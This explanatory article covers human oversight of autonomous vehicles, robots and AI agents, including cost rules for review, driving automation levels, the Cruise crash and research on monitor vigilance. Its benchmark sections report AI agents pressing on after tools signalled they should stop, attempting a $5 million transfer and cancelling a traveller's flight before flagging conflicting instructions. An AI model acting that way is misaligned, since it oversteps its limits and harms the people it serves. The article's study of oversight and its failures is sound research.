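# Human oversight of autonomous systems: lessons from vehicles, robots and software agents

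## What does it mean for a person to oversee an autonomous system?

Human oversight means watching a machine that acts by itself, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The machine may be a car that steers itself, a warehouse robot, or an AI agent, which is software built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, browsers or payment systems. These systems are autonomous because they choose and take actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. In practice, a person nearly always sets the task, and the same person or someone else answers the alarms or checks the results.

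*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the system's risks sufficiently. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, a bystander who happens to notice a fault is not overseeing the system. An organisation has to give someone the job and train them for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter standard than having a person present. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems.

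### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a person directs a machine without working it by hand. The idea is much older than language models. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan drew it as two control loops, one inside the other, in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

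An underwater robot that inspects a pipeline can be controlled through two loops. In the inner loop, a computer on the robot measures depth and position many times a second and adjusts the thrusters without human involvement. In the outer loop, a person at the surface tells the robot which stretch of pipe to follow, looks at what it sends back, and changes the instructions. This division is most useful when the connection between the person and the robot is slow or has little bandwidth. Someone steering by hand from delayed images would keep correcting errors that had already changed. If the robot makes the fast corrections itself, the delay only slows the person's instructions.

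Sheridan listed the person's remaining jobs: plan, teach the machine its task, monitor its work, discover when it fails or finishes, intervene in an emergency or to reprogram it, and learn from experience. In a later short statement in *Automation*, Sheridan replaced discovering problems with diagnosing them, which is harder. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a textbook chapter, compares the arrangement to working through "a talented assistant". Before deciding whether to step in, the supervisor has to estimate what state the system is in and whether it needs human skill.

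That estimate depends on the picture of the process in her head, and Sheridan was careful to separate how definite such a picture is from how accurate it is. He measured knowledge as a fall in entropy, meaning uncertainty. An operator who thinks four states of a plant equally likely, and then becomes sure of one, has gained log₂ 4 = 2 bits of knowledge, whether or not she is right. Accuracy needs another measure, which he called calibration. One version is

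C = Σ q log(q/p),

where p is the probability that the operator gives to each state and q is the reference, either the truth or somebody else's estimate. C is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. If the operator gives a state no chance at all (p = 0) and it does have some chance, C is infinite. Sheridan's explanation is that no amount of evidence can raise a belief that starts at zero. A supervisor who has completely ruled out a kind of failure could, by this reckoning, look straight at the readings that reveal it and learn nothing.

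### Four ways to arrange it

Supervisory control does not specify when the person gets involved. There are four common arrangements, most easily told apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under prior approval, the system does not act until a person agrees. An assistant program, for example, drafts a reply to an email but does not send it until its owner presses the button. Under monitoring with veto, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when a car holds its lane and speed on the motorway unless the driver brakes or steers. Under help on request, the machine works alone until it meets a case it cannot handle. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a sofa sends an alert to its owner's phone, and if she ignores the alert, the robot stays where it is. Under after-the-fact review, a person checks what the system has already done. A spam filter sorts email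 all week, and on Friday somebody looks through the junk folder for messages that should not be there.

Many writers call prior approval "human in the loop" and monitoring with veto "human on the loop". Both phrases are common in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the first means that a person must start the attack and the second that a person may abort it. Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" for people who help train a model, for instance by labelling data, so "prior approval" and "monitoring with veto" are less likely to be misread.

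Few real systems use only one arrangement. The same mailbox may filter spam automatically but hold every outgoing draft for approval. Gaube and colleagues work through a larger case, a hospital where an AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist checks the tool's findings as they arrive and overrides the wrong ones. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's accuracy. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. Gaube and colleagues sort this work into three layers. In the real-time layer, people act on single outputs. In the systemic layer, they redesign or retrain the system, and in the compliance layer, they enforce rules and contracts. The distinction is useful because people working in the last two layers can find problems that may not show in any single case, such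 as an unfair pattern across a thousand decisions.

### How much of the task the machine does

Some parts of a system's work can also be much more automated than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. With the hospital's tool, for example, the scanner gathers the images and the software analyses them, marking suspect regions and giving a probability of bleeding, but a doctor decides on the treatment and carries it out. An agent that pays invoices might run all four stages itself for sums up to a certain limit and stop after the third stage for larger ones.

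For the decision stage, engineers often use a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Three of the arrangements above correspond to steps five to seven. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at step six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at step seven it acts and then reports to the person. Help on request doesn't fit a single step because the degree of automation changes from case to case.

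Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers should judge each choice first by its effect on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Researchers dispute whether the model can predict those effects. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move from artificial experiments towards the problems of real operating environments. The four stages are still good for describing what a system does, but less reliable for predicting how well its supervisor will cope.

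### The driving levels, by who must respond

The car industry has its own scale of six levels, based on how roles are divided. SAE International, an association of engineers, sets it out in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The definitions below come from a technically equivalent text, ISO and SAE International (2021), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The levels are easiest to follow by asking who must respond when the automation cannot handle a situation.

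| Level | What the automation does | Who must respond when it cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake for a moment | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| 1 | Steering or speed | The driver, at once |
| 2 | Steering and speed | The driver, at once |
| 3 | All of the driving, within its operating limits | A person who stands ready to take over on request |
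| 4 | All of the driving, within its operating limits | The system itself |
| 5 | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system itself |

A system's operating limits are the conditions in which engineers designed it to work alone. For vehicles, the formal term is "operational design domain". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. According to the guide, a developer who states a feature's automation level and operating domain promises the public what the feature can do.

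When a car leaves its operating limits or part of it fails, either a person or the system has to bring it to a safe state. The safe fallback is the state that a system enters by itself when it cannot continue and no person helps. For vehicles, ISO and SAE use the term "minimal risk condition", which they define as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. In one of their examples, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Stopping in the lane can also qualify. Their definition is a little wider than the one used here because it includes cases at lower levels of automation where the driver brings the car to that state.

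The important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system may be able to reach a safe stop in some places, such as on a road with a clear shoulder, but it cannot guarantee one everywhere within its operating limits. It therefore needs a person who can take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after alerting her to do so. If she does not respond, a separate function in the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without her help. Its designers may even prevent the occupant from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. The staff of a driverless fleet still authorise trips, handle emergencies and provide remote assistance.

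An SAE level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street. The level describes the role that the design gives to a person, whatever she actually does, so it is not evidence that anyone is paying attention. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while a cruise-control feature is on. She is still the driver, but she is neglecting the job.

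### What an intervention needs

For an intervention to work, the person needs five things: notice, understanding, time, authority and skill.

Noticing means that some sign of trouble reaches the overseer. In two of the Level 3 examples from ISO and SAE, the person in the driving seat feels a tyre burst but cannot feel a radar sensor fail, and so depends on the car's request to intervene. Understanding means reading the sign correctly, which includes knowing what the system would do if left alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations and transparency from the machine do not guarantee correct understanding.

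Time is what remains between the warning sign and the harm once the person has worked out what is happening. In a car, this may be seconds. Someone reviewing last week's payments has hours to think about each one, but the money has already been sent. Authority means having both permission to act and the access needed to do so. A formal right to stop the system may have little effect if the person's employer sets productivity targets that reward accepting its output quickly. The person also needs the skill to take over. A driver, for example, must be able to drive in the conditions that the car could not handle.

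Gaube and colleagues group the conditions differently, with three for monitoring (the information is available, the overseer detects it, and she interprets it correctly) and two for intervening (she is capable of acting, and the action is feasible). They count willingness and coordination with other overseers as parts of capability. In any such list, every condition has to hold at once. If each of the five held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only about 59 cases out of 100 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real conditions are not independent, since a person short of time also understands less. Detection alone is a problem, because people are poor at long stretches of passive watching.

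### Why keep a person at all?

People most often justify human oversight as a way to catch errors. This reason is also the easiest to test, because one can count the harmful mistakes a system makes and work out the catch rate, the share that the overseer notices and stops. A full account must also include the damage overseers cause, since a person can override a correct output. Gaube and colleagues point to research in which human oversight added errors and biases. If the machine is better than its supervisor at telling good outputs from bad, catching errors is no longer a reason to have a supervisor.

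Human oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. Some decisions require a judgement about what is fair or acceptable, and there is no record of correct answers to check them against. An automated hiring system may apply its criteria without error, but the criteria themselves may be unfair. Oversight also matters for legitimacy, because a person refused a job or a benefit may reasonably want another person to have considered the case, even if the answer would have been the same. An overseer who serves these purposes needs discretion and time to think, and the share of errors she catches is a poor measure of how well she does it.

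The remaining reason is that people want someone to be responsible for the outcome. But an organisation can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues regard this illusion of control as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight. For example, a manager who signs off 500 automated decisions an hour is responsible for all of them but has only about seven seconds to consider each. Adding people does not necessarily solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would spread between them until neither really held it. Sheridan had already listed the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation alienates the people who work with it.

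## When should a machine act alone, ask a person or stop?

People have limited attention, and an organisation that asks them to review every automated decision for a few seconds may gain very little. It usually does better to choose which actions a person should review. One way to choose is to compare the time and effort a review takes with the harm it prevents.

Suppose a machine is about to pay an invoice, and its owner can either let it go ahead or have a person check first. Six quantities matter:

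- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes through
- r, the reviewer's catch rate
- c, the cost of the review, including the delay
- f, the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses
- k, the cost of each wrongful refusal

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the owner always pays c. The reviewer still misses some wrong actions, which leaves a loss of p(1 − r)L, and her wrongful refusals add (1 − p)fk. Review therefore pays when

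c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fk < pL,

which simplifies to

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·k.

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of using her, including the damage she does by refusing good actions.

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays the invoices. One payment in 100 is wrong, and a clerk who checks them catches 70% of the wrong ones. Each check costs $15. The clerk also refuses 2% of the correct payments, and each of these refusals costs $50 in late fees and phone calls. The average cost of reviewing a payment is therefore 15 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 50 = $15.99. If a wrong payment loses the company L dollars, review prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.70 × L = 0.007L, so it saves money when L is above about $2,284. If the company loses the whole amount of any wrong payment, the clerk should check invoices larger than that and let the agent pay the rest.

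If her catch rate falls to 20%, the threshold rises to about $7,995, because weaker review is worth its cost only when the potential loss is larger. Under this rule, a manager who finds that the clerk is missing most of the errors should send her fewer invoices until she has better information or more time. The invoices between the old and new thresholds are as risky as before, so they need some other protection, such as an automatic match against purchase orders.

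A good filter has the opposite effect. If software can pick out a group of invoices of which 5% are wrong, it is worth paying the original clerk to check any invoice in that group above about $456.

The rule uses averages, so it doesn't account for how r varies with L. A forger tries to make a large invoice look ordinary, so r may be lowest where L is highest. Averages also understate the risk to a small company that one bad payment could bankrupt, which should review more than the expected loss suggests. The rule also leaves out purposes of oversight other than catching errors, such as fairness and legitimacy.

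### Time and reversibility

A review must also finish before the damage is permanent. If T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which the harm becomes irreversible, an intervention can work only when

T > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

Researchers who study drivers divide the delay in much the same way. The engineering consultancy Exponent divides it into detection, identification, decision and response in a crash analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. According to Exponent, most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within 1.5 seconds, but they typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Those figures are for people already driving, and someone who has to take back control first may need longer.

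When the time condition fails, r is zero for that kind of failure, however skilled the overseer is. The left side of the cost rule is then zero, so the review isn't worthwhile however large the loss. The money should go toward preventing the error or gaining time.

Prior approval gains time by making the machine wait, and that delay counts toward c. Monitoring with veto needs a T long enough for a person who may be looking elsewhere to respond. After-the-fact review can correct an action only if its effects are still repairable. Designers can often move an action from one group to another. For example, if the company holds each payment for a day before releasing it, a clerk who would have been too late can still cancel it.

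Reversibility also changes L, the loss that remains after any recovery. If the company can recover half of each wrong payment, the invoice threshold for review doubles to about $4,569.

### Chow, Horvitz and learning to defer

The theory behind this kind of rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program that classifies images or characters may reject a case instead of guessing. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The program should give its most probable answer if that answer's probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise reject the case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the same rule in terms of loss, so that the program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

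For an invoice, Chow's rule becomes pL > c, which is the cost rule above with a perfect reviewer (r = 1 and f = 0). On a $2,000 invoice, a perfect reviewer is worth $15 whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.75%. That threshold rises to about 1.14% for the clerk who catches 70% of errors and about 4% for the clerk who catches 20%.

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to a program that could also ask questions. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, which read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for her to correct, depending on that probability and the likely benefits and drawbacks of each option.

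To compare acting with doing nothing, Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may act or not and the user may want the action or not. Let B be the benefit of acting when she wants it and H the harm of acting when she doesn't. The two options are equally good at the probability

p* = H / (H + B),

and the program should act above it. If an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, p* is 75%.

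Horvitz also counted a needless question as a burden on the user. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended on how likely she was to want help. He recommended doing only part of a job when the system was too unsure to do all of it. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. An invoice agent could similarly prepare a doubtful payment without sending it.

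Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing over a case, but the actual loss depends on who receives the case. Learning to defer, a newer branch of machine learning, takes the person's mistakes into account. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a system to minimise the machine's expected loss on the cases it keeps plus the expert's expected loss on the cases it hands over.

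A machine should sometimes ask a person when it is fairly sure and not ask when it is much less sure, because the person may be even more likely to be wrong. Suppose that asking a clerk about an invoice is as bad as a 5% chance of error. On one invoice, the machine has a 10% chance of being wrong and the clerk 1%, so it should ask, because 1 + 5 is less than 10. On another, in a language the clerk reads badly, the machine has a 40% chance of being wrong and the clerk 45%, so asking her would make things worse even though the machine is much less certain.

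To apply this, an organisation needs to know how well its reviewers do on different kinds of cases, which is expensive to find out. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* accounts for the cost of consulting experts during training. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also considers what information to buy for the expert, because a source that corrects one person's mistake may not help another much. For some invoices, then, it may be worth paying for a check of the supplier's bank details before the clerk sees the request.

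### When the machine is confidently wrong

All these rules need an estimate of p, which the machine often supplies. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about one in 100 of the payments it gives a 1% chance of error should turn out to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of case and reports better results on remote-sensing images. This method requires some knowledge of where the estimates are wrong.

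A bad estimate can lead an agent to pay a forged invoice without asking. Suppose the invoice is for $10,000 and the true chance that it is wrong is 5%, but the agent estimates 0.1%. The agent then calculates that a review costing about $16 would prevent only 0.001 × 0.7 × 10,000 = $7 of expected loss, so it pays. The review would actually prevent $350 of expected loss. Making the agent a little more cautious hardly helps, because it ranks this invoice among the safest and the clerk would have to check almost everything else first.

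An AI agent that decides when to ask has the same weakness, even if it never calculates a probability. Chat assistants used to ask few questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored them on whether they asked clarifying questions and found an average of 24.2%, with 12 of the older models under 10%. The newest models at the time scored 62% to 81%. But noticing that a request is vague is easier than noticing halfway through a job that something is missing.

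*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder skill of working out what to ask. It used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing fact only if asked about it specifically. When given all the facts at the start, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from between 67% and 85% to between 1% and 9%.

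The benchmark's design exaggerates the fall, because an agent that finds four of five gaps still fails the task. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it was also low. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, found 61% of the gaps there and 35% in the programming tasks. Some models formed wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Others recognized their uncertainty but still made the error, or asked broad questions that didn't address the missing information.

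An agent should not ask about everything. Trinh and colleagues score agents on the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets 14.5% on the combined measure. When they trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. The gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

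Agents also go ahead when they already have the information that should stop them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and should refuse or ask in the other, where a single changed detail makes the action wrong. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, while choosing at random whether to act would achieve at most 25%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. They were no more careful when the action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

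In some of these tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, a tool had returned evidence that the agent should stop, but it carried on. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, in environments generated by software, so the exact scores should be read with some caution. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, did slightly better at restraint than at action, which suggests that the usual imbalance toward action isn't inevitable.

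An agent may ask at the right time and still not learn the fact it needs. Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. After an agent proposed an incorrect plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Benchmarks with a simulated person who always has the answer, such as the one by Trinh and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much asking would help at work.

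The person may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that compete for one person's attention. In its procurement task, an agent has four suppliers and must choose the cheapest one that can deliver in time, but it hasn't been told the deadline. It can search for the deadline in a packet of documents, most or all of them decoys, or ask the person. It can also do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating each supplier's total cost. When there is enough of this work, a slow reply causes little delay, so asking early wastes less time than it would if the agent sat idle while waiting.

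### Triggers set by the machine, a rule or a person

A question from the agent takes little of a person's time and can reveal an ambiguity nobody foresaw. But it does little to prevent errors the agent makes confidently, for the reasons above.

A rule can depend on facts rather than on the agent's confidence. It might require approval for any invoice above $2,284, any payment to a new bank account, or any command that deletes files. Software outside the model can enforce the rule before the agent acts. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks an agent's action if the instructions are incomplete, a verification is missing or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then sends the case for clarification, for a limited check or to a person.

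Rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. A supplier can split a $6,000 invoice into three of $2,000 and stay under the limit, which is one reason a firm might also cap the total it pays per day. If a rule is too broad and sends the clerk hundreds of harmless requests, her attention may fall, which would lower r.

The person can also intervene without being asked. Horvitz wanted users to be able to start or end an automated service directly, because a program that acts under uncertainty will sometimes choose badly. The clerk may know that a supplier went bankrupt this morning, a fact that neither the agent nor the rule takes into account. But she has to notice the payment in time, and her catch rate needs to be measured like any other.

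These triggers miss different things, so a sensible design uses rules for large or irreversible actions, lets the agent ask about ambiguities, and gives the person a working stop control. It should also send her a random sample of the payments that nothing flagged. Without that sample, the company has little chance of learning how often the agent is wrong when it is confident, and can only guess at p.

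### When the fallback does the harm

Stopping can also be risky, because a machine often has to take further action to reach its safe fallback, and that action can be wrong.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane. A driverless Cruise car with no passengers then struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it began to move again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

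Exponent's analysis for Cruise traces the second movement to software that misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was designed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting its position. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

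A simpler trigger stopped the car. Her body resisted its movement, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. The software had still not recognised that a person was underneath. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without that wheel-slip rule, the car might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

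Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody time to intervene. The time condition therefore failed, but only because of how Cruise had designed the car, which could have stayed where it was until someone answered. Koopman argues that after a collision a short wait for remote help is justified even if the car blocks traffic, and that a car should not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including any underneath it.

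The cost rule supports him under almost any plausible numbers. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a short wait costs $100 and remote staff would catch 70% of fatal mistakes, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of such a mistake is above about one in 70,000. This car had just hit something that its collision rules treated as a possible pedestrian. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have felt pressure to avoid leaving cars stopped in the road, because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging.

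Staying still is not always right. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing, for example, needs to get off it. The designer has to compare the available fallbacks in the situation where the car will use them, and allow for the chance that the car has misread that situation.

Software agents can also leave people worse off by stopping at the wrong point. In one test by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight and only then stopped to flag that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left her without a flight. An agent that confirms the new booking before cancelling the old one can stop at any step without stranding her.

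## Why do people who monitor automation miss its failures?

Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes, and people who monitor automation often catch fewer than its designers expect. Carelessness is only part of the reason. Watching a machine that nearly always works is difficult, and automation removes much of what would help a person do it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. It begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them by automating every task he knows how to automate. The operator must do the remaining tasks, usually with little support, while also watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

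Suppose an automatic controller keeps the temperature in a chemical plant steady for two years and then breaks down. A practised operator could bring the temperature back with a few well-timed adjustments. But this skill fades without use, so after two years of watching, a once-practised operator may overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. If the temperature swings after she takes over, she also has trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or her own control is poor. The unusual conditions that made her take over also call for more skill than a normal day.

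The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves, which people learn by acting on a process and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. Finally, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act without that preparation.

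Bainbridge thought part of the monitoring task was impossible. A computer may weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to find the computer's mistakes. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller lets in more water, and the level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail in ways that operators would easily notice.

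Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in operator training. The paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements, but other researchers have tested several of its steps.

### Attention over time

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half hour of a two-hour session. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate rose only slightly.

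People were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of Mackworth's clock test. Bainbridge cites his work for a somewhat stronger claim than the test supports, that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But the test's signals came every two and a half minutes on average, and a good automatic system may run for weeks between failures. A person with nothing to do may also find a distraction, as the safety driver of an Uber test car did before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

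Most supervisors have other work as well. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to notice and fix the ones the software missed.

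For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it switched between those two rates from one block to the next. The people with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. Those with steady reliability caught far fewer, with no significant difference between those who had the better software and those who had the worse. Each of those two groups had only six people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people who had had steady reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

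*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments of this type with 40 people. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the reliability was steady or not. This makes "complacency" a slightly unfair name. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers warned participants that the automation was imperfect but told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks because the gauges were automated, so people who looked at the gauges less often were partly following instructions. An office worker who approves an agent's actions between her own tasks is in much the same position.

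Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. One form is missing a fault because the machine gave no warning, which researchers call an error of omission. Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a doctor prescribes the drug a program recommends even though the patient's notes list an allergy to it.

### When errors are rare

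Even an alert monitor has trouble with rare errors. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of wrong actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. In 100,000 actions there are 100 errors, and she catches 80. She also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 sound actions, so only 80 of her 1,079 alarms, or about 7%, are correct.

With the symbols of the cost rule, where p is the chance that an action is wrong, r the catch rate and f the share of sound actions wrongly refused, the share of alarms that are right is

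pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When errors are very rare, the share of a monitor's refusals that are right depends much more on how often she refuses sound actions than on how many errors she catches. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and she catches every error but also refuses 1% of sound actions, only about 9% of her refusals will be right. If she catches 80% of errors and refuses only 0.1% of sound actions, about 44% will be right.

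If a monitor simply decides to raise fewer false alarms, she will also miss more errors. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, assumes that each action looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the monitor chooses a level of suspicion above which she intervenes. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor who raises that level enough to cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of correct actions will catch about 53% of errors instead of 80%.

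The monitor has a strong incentive to make that change. More than nine in ten of her interventions turn out to be unnecessary, and each may delay a colleague or annoy a customer. The errors she lets through may not come to light for months, if at all. A monitor who learns from what she sees will therefore learn to intervene less. This would happen even to someone who was fully rested, trying hard and still paying attention. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many harmless requests, adds to the problem.

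### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor may notice a failure and still respond badly because she doesn't know what was happening before it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A 1995 study examined it using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules, did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept before the failure made a large difference. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mainly to passively taking in information instead of working with it.

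By 2014, researchers had pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or had more authority within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and how well people performed.

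| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt once it broke down, as Bainbridge had argued. But only five of the nine experiments on takeover found that more automation made takeover worse. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which covers one of the 18 experiments, reports an exception to the trend, in which awareness rose with automation and performance after a breakdown hardly changed. Most of the experiments used students as participants, and the pooled figures record only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were.

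The researchers also looked separately at six experiments comparing a system that only analysed information with one that also chose the action. The correlation with takeover performance was −0.90, which suggests that performance suffers most when people stop choosing the action themselves. Only two of the six experiments measured takeover after a breakdown, so this figure is a weak basis for a design rule, though it is a good reason for more research. It has attracted attention because it offers designers a clear boundary.

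### Does adding a person improve the result?

Experiments on monitoring measure what people miss, but a manager may care more about whether a person and a machine together do better than either would alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. So a company that gives its staff AI will often see an improvement, and may not realise that the AI would have done better still without the staff.

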